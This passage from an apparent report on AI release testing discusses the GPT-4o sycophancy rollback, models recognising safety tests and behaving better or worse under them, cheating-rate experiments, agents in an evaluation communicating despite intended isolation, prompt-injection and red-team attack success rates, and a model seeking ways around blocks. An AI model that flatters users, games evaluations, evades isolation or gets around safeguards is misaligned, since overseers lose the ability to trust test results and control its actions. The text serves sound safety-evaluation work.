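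The release began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday, OpenAI could see that the model was not behaving as intended. That night the company changed the system prompt, the model's standing instructions, to reduce the harm. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

A larger A/B test would probably have strengthened the case for release. Users sometimes prefer agreeable answers, so a model could score higher because of the fault OpenAI needed to find. The test was also a poor independent check because it used the same kind of rating that OpenAI had just begun to use as a reward in training. The expert testers' feedback was vaguer, but it correctly suggested a problem.

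Afterwards, OpenAI began adding sycophancy evaluations to its release process. It also committed to treating problems with hallucination, deception, reliability or personality as possible reasons to block a release, even when the only evidence is a proxy measurement or a tester's judgement and the A/B results look good. It planned to add an optional early testing phase for some updates, give hands-on testing more weight, and publicly explain the known limitations of each update. These changes address the missing measurement, which a larger sample could not have done. They still depend on someone noticing or anticipating the next behaviour that the tests don't measure.

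### Models that recognise tests

Bias can also arise when a test measures the right behaviour but the model recognises that it is being tested. Researchers call this recognition evaluation awareness, and often measure it by counting the chains of thought that mention a possible test.

The most detailed measurements within one training process come from Bharadwaj and Kirk's *Tracing Eval-Awareness Emergence Through Training of OLMo 3* (2026). They gave the same 444 safety prompts to published intermediate checkpoints of OLMo 3, an open model, and collected eight replies to each prompt. At the end of pretraining, the initial training on large amounts of text, about 1.2% of the chains of thought mentioned a test. The rate was much higher during supervised fine-tuning, in which the model imitates example answers. It fell sharply after preference training, in which the model learns to favour the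 better of two answers, and rose again during reinforcement learning.

Bharadwaj and Kirk tested ten checkpoints from the reinforcement-learning stage of OLMo 3.1. From the first checkpoint to the last, the rate rose about 1.5-fold on average across five benchmarks, and 2- to 2.5-fold on Fortress, whose prompts are more realistic and produced the fewest mentions.

The training data probably explain part of the earlier pattern. For 6,735 safety prompts that appeared in both datasets, 21% of the example answers used in supervised fine-tuning mentioned a test, compared with 8% of the preferred answers used in preference training. Bharadwaj and Kirk could not examine the reinforcement-learning data because the model's developers had not published them.

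*Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau, 2026) tested the released OLMo 3 checkpoints on 1,000 prompts from MASK, an honesty test. The table gives the share of replies in which a grader found at least a weak sign of evaluation awareness.

| Training stage | 7 billion parameters | 32 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | 0.5% | 0.9% |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 3.7% | 3.4% |
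| Preference training | 2.5% | 3.8% |
| Final reasoning model | 3.2% | 6.1% |

Preference training did not lower the larger model's recognition rate on these prompts, so the drop that Bharadwaj and Kirk found may depend on the test. Both studies found that checkpoints from different training stages recognise tests at different rates.

A developer also needs to know how much a model's behaviour changes when it recognises a test. In a study by Goodfire and the UK AI Security Institute, about 3–6% of replies mentioned a test. Refusals of harmful requests were 3 to 18 percentage points more common among those replies than among the rest. If the mention caused the whole difference, it would raise the overall refusal rate by at most about 1.1 points. Some of the difference probably comes from the prompts, since an obviously harmful request makes both a mention of testing and a refusal more likely.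 Bharadwaj and Kirk built on this study by comparing replies to the same question. Reinforcement learning still seemed to increase the effect, but the results varied widely.

*Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (OpenAI, 2026) reports a larger rise during part of the training of OpenAI's o3 model. Explicit recognition of alignment tests grew from 2% to 20.6% before any safety training, while this kind of recognition stayed at zero on capability tests. Yet in many of the test scenarios, misbehaviour stayed similarly high or increased. More recognition therefore doesn't always mean a larger positive bias.

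#### Recognition that leaves no trace in the text

A developer can't rule out bias by checking that the model never mentions a test. Heidari and colleagues studied six models and found that the internal activity of each one distinguished test prompts from ordinary ones better than chance. On individual prompts, this signal barely predicted whether the model mentioned a test, with correlations below 0.19.

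In *Towards Measuring and Detecting Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, Montoya, Haskins and Adams trained models to write a certain kind of code annotation more often in test-like settings. When they removed every detected mention of testing from one model's reasoning, a gap of 7.0% between test-like and ordinary settings remained. In a smaller model, the remaining gap was 65.3%. Because the gaps were trained in deliberately, the experiment shows that such a gap can persist without any detected mention of testing in the reasoning, but not how common this is.

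The o3 results include a similar but ambiguous case. In a scenario about falsifying records, OpenAI found that reasoning about oversight or grading fell from 54.9% to 2.7% from late reinforcement learning to release, while misbehaviour fell from 95.2% to 0.7%. OpenAI could not yet tell whether the model had become better behaved or had stopped writing down the reasoning that makes it behave well under test.

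#### Evidence from released models

Recent models from several developers recognize tests more often than earlier ones did. Anthropic reported in June 2026 that Claude Sonnet 5 mentioned significantly more often than its predecessors that it was being tested. *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to 'game' safety tests* (Chow, 2026) reports that Chinese models went from almost no test recognition to nearly the level of American models within a few months.

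How test recognition affects behaviour is harder to establish. For Claude Opus 4.8, Anthropic suppressed the internal activity associated with being tested and found moderately more misbehaviour in 200 audit scenarios. Suppressing unrelated activity had a similar but smaller effect, and the intervention also made the answers worse in general, so test recognition probably explains only part of the change. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (Cheema, 2026) discusses the November system card for Mythos 5.2, in which Anthropic's automated review concluded that test recognition had shaped a real choice in 43% of audit transcripts, up from 32–36% for three earlier models. Cheema criticises Anthropic for giving almost no estimate of whether those choices became better or worse, or by how much.

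One small experiment suggests that the bias can differ greatly between successive versions. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports results on a task that tempts a model to cheat, with and without an opening line saying that the task was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. The line cut Claude Fable 5.2's cheating rate from 34% to 7%, but Fable 5.1's only from 57% to 53%. Fable 5.2's cheating rate was thus 46 percentage points lower than Fable 5.1's with the line, but only 23 points lower without it. The result is tentative and covers a single task, but a correction estimated on the older version would have been far too small for the newer one.

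The bias can also make a model look less safe in tests than it is in real use. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) compared agents' decisions in OpenAI's safety tests with similar decisions in real use, and all six models did worse in the tests. Telling a model that it was being evaluated made no significant difference, but telling it what the test measured changed its success rate substantially, in one direction if the description was correct and in the other if it was incorrect. The models with the largest gaps were those that most often guessed the purpose of the test wrongly. A developer's tests may therefore lead it to reject a good checkpoint.

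### Lowering the limit to allow for bias

If the developer can name a largest plausible bias, *B*, it can subtract *B* from the limit, *h*. A candidate that breaks the original limit in use has a measured rate of at least *h* − *B*, so the bound on false acceptances holds again, provided the actual bias is no larger than *B*.

The next table shows how much the adjustment worsens the results when the checkpoints have no bias. Each checkpoint receives 500 harmful requests, and the chance of falsely accepting any one checkpoint is at most 5%.

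| Assumed bias | Limit on the measured rate | Failures allowed | D (1.3%) passes | E (2%) passes | F (3%) passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5% | 16 | over 99% | 97% | 67% |
| 1 point | 4% | 12 | 98% | 79% | 26% |
| 2 points | 3% | 8 | 79% | 33% | 4% |
| 3 points | 2% | 4 | 22% | 3% | under 0.1% |
| 4 points | 1% | 1 | 1% | under 0.1% | under 0.1% |

An allowance of one point is workable here, but three points would exclude almost every useful checkpoint. Larger tests would help D and E pass, though only to a limited extent. With an assumed bias of two points, F could not reliably pass a test of any size, because its rate would be exactly at the adjusted limit.

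The developer can also use the table in reverse, to find how much bias would overturn its decision. People can agree on this threshold even if they disagree about the actual bias. If a checkpoint fails four times in 500 requests, the 95% upper bound on its failure rate under test conditions is about 1.8%. Unless the test result was unusually lucky, the failure rate in use could exceed 5% only if the bias were greater than 3.2 percentage points.

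For rare failures, the allowance should be a ratio, like the tolerance. Assuming failures are twice as common in use as in tests would reduce a 2% limit to 1%. The evidence on test recognition doesn't support any general value for either allowance, so the developer needs to estimate each one for its own tests, for instance by replaying past tasks from real users, as OpenAI did for GPT-6 Astra.

### Test runs that influence each other

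The calculations also assume that one test run doesn't affect another. METR, an outside organisation that evaluates AI models, found that about 1,200 agents in an OpenAI evaluation had communicated with each other, although OpenAI had meant to isolate them (*Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, 2026).

In such a case, the developer can't count the 1,200 runs as independent tests. If they all form one cluster, the earlier formula for shared templates gives about 92 effective tests at a correlation ρ of 0.01, and about ten at 0.1.

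The effective size can never exceed 1/ρ, however many runs the developer adds. That limit is 100 when ρ is 0.01 and ten when ρ is 0.1. When runs are correlated because they share templates, the developer can write new templates, but here every new run joins the same cluster. If none of the 1,200 runs failed and the runs were independent, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate would be 0.25%. With 92 effective tests it would be about 3.2%, and with ten about 26%.

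Even these figures are optimistic, because communication can change the failure rate as well as the correlation. Agents that exchange information may do things that none of them would do alone. If the product will run agents separately, a test in which they communicate measures the wrong situation. If it will run them together, the developer should test whole groups and count each group as one observation. In either case, the developer must check that the separate agents or groups are isolated from each other, and set aside the error calculation if they are not.

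### Failures too rare to observe

When a candidate completes *n* independent tests without a failure, the 95% upper bound on its failure rate is about 3/*n*. After 10,000 such tests, the bound is 0.03%.

A popular model might handle 100 million requests in a short time. A failure rate of 0.03% would then mean 30,000 failures, and the test results can't rule this out. Lowering the bound to one in a million would take three million tests without a failure. At the earlier prices, these would cost about $132,000 for single requests and $12 million for agent tasks. To show with 95% confidence that the chance of even one failure in use is at most 5%, the developer would need about 58 times as many tests as there will be uses.

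Using an average success rate to predict the result of repeated attacks can also mislead. Anthropic tested Claude Opus 4.7 against prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that the model reads. With extended reasoning off, 0.39% of attempts succeeded across 14 computer-use scenarios. If every attempt had the same independent chance of success, about 54% of scenarios would have at least one success in 200 attempts. Three of the 14 (21%) did. Some scenarios are evidently much more vulnerable than others, so the average rate does not reliably predict how often a persistent attacker will succeed against a particular one.

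Some methods therefore study how the risk varies between requests. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) estimates the probability that each test request produces a given harmful behaviour. Most of these probabilities are tiny, but the highest grow in a regular way as the number of requests increases. The paper extends this trend using extreme-value theory, the branch of statistics that engineers use to predict floods higher than any on record. Its forecasts worked for up to about a thousand times as many requests as were tested.

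Another approach, importance sampling, searches for inputs that make the failure more likely and then corrects for how rarely those inputs occur. *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton) compares it with a method that extrapolates from the model's internal calculations. Importance sampling did better, and both beat ordinary random testing. The experiments used small models and precisely defined input distributions, which a developer doesn't have for real users.

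These methods can make a limited test budget go further, but they replace missing observations with assumptions. Jones and colleagues' forecast depends on test requests resembling those in use and on the trend continuing beyond the data. If a failure depends on a situation that never appears in the tests, such as a new tool, the observed trend may not reflect it. Any bias in the evaluation also carries over into the forecast. A developer can reasonably use such a forecast to decide where to add safeguards or which checkpoint to investigate further, but not as an upper bound with a known error rate.

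### Changes after testing

The developer's guarantee applies only to the system the developer tested. Before release, the developer may rewrite the system prompt, add filters, connect new tools, or compress the model by storing its weights less precisely to make it cheaper to run. Each change can alter the failure rates, so the deployed system is statistically a different candidate even when it came from the chosen checkpoint.

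When Anthropic tested Mythos 5.1 on claude.ai, the safety instructions in the system prompt improved the model's handling of harmful requests. Added safeguards can also change which model looks best. Anthropic ran browser attacks, written by professional red-teamers, with ten attempts in each of 129 environments. The table gives the share of attempts that succeeded when the models used extended reasoning.

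| Model | Without added safeguards | With added safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 31.5% | 0.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 40.0% | 4.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 50.7% | 23.6% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 5.9% | 2.4% |

Without the safeguards, Mythos Preview was far more robust than Opus 4.8. With them, at least one attack succeeded in five environments for Opus 4.8 and eight for Mythos Preview, a difference that could be due to chance. A developer choosing between them based on the tests without safeguards would have relied on an advantage that disappeared in the product. The same company's safeguards did much less in computer-use tests, where they lowered the success rate of single attacks on Opus 4.8 only from 7.1% to 5.1%.

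A filter that only withholds answers can't increase the share of single requests that receive a harmful answer, but more complicated safeguards can have side effects. Mowshowitz reports that Claude Opus 5 scored as less aligned when its classifiers were switched on, because Opus 4.8, which scores worse on those measures, then affected the results. In agent tasks, a model may also look for a way around a block, as Anthropic saw Mythos 5.1 do in rare cases during internal use.

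The safest approach is to run the confirmation test on the complete product, with the final weights, instructions, filters and tools. If something changes later, the developer can give the old and new versions the same test items and apply the non-inferiority rule described earlier, with the margin set to the largest acceptable increase in failures.

### What the procedures still control

If a valid procedure has a 5% error rate, there is at most a 5% chance that it will approve a candidate whose failure rate *under the test conditions* exceeds the limit. Presenting that figure as the chance of releasing a model that is unsafe in use is false precision when the evaluation bias is unknown and may be larger than the sampling error. To apply the failure-rate limit to real use, the developer has to add the bias.

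Controlling random error is still useful because it helps the developer decide what to spend money on next. More requests may well change the decision if a checkpoint has been tested on only 59. If it has been tested on 5,000 and the developer can't rule out a two-point bias, the money would be better spent on more realistic tests or a small trial with real users.

A formal procedure also requires the developer to write down the limits it sets on each risk, the population of requests, the independence assumption and the exact system under test, so others can challenge each of them. Writing down limits might have made it obvious to OpenAI that its release process for GPT-4o had no test for sycophancy, a risk the company had already discussed, though it wouldn't have told the company how much sycophancy to tolerate.

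Estimates of the bias also have sampling error. Suppose a checkpoint fails 2% of the time under test and 3% in use. The developer would need about 1,950 independent observations from testing and as many from use for the measured gap to average twice its standard error. With 200 of each, the standard error would be about 1.6 percentage points, and the developer would probably miss a bias large enough to make an unsafe checkpoint appear to meet the limit.
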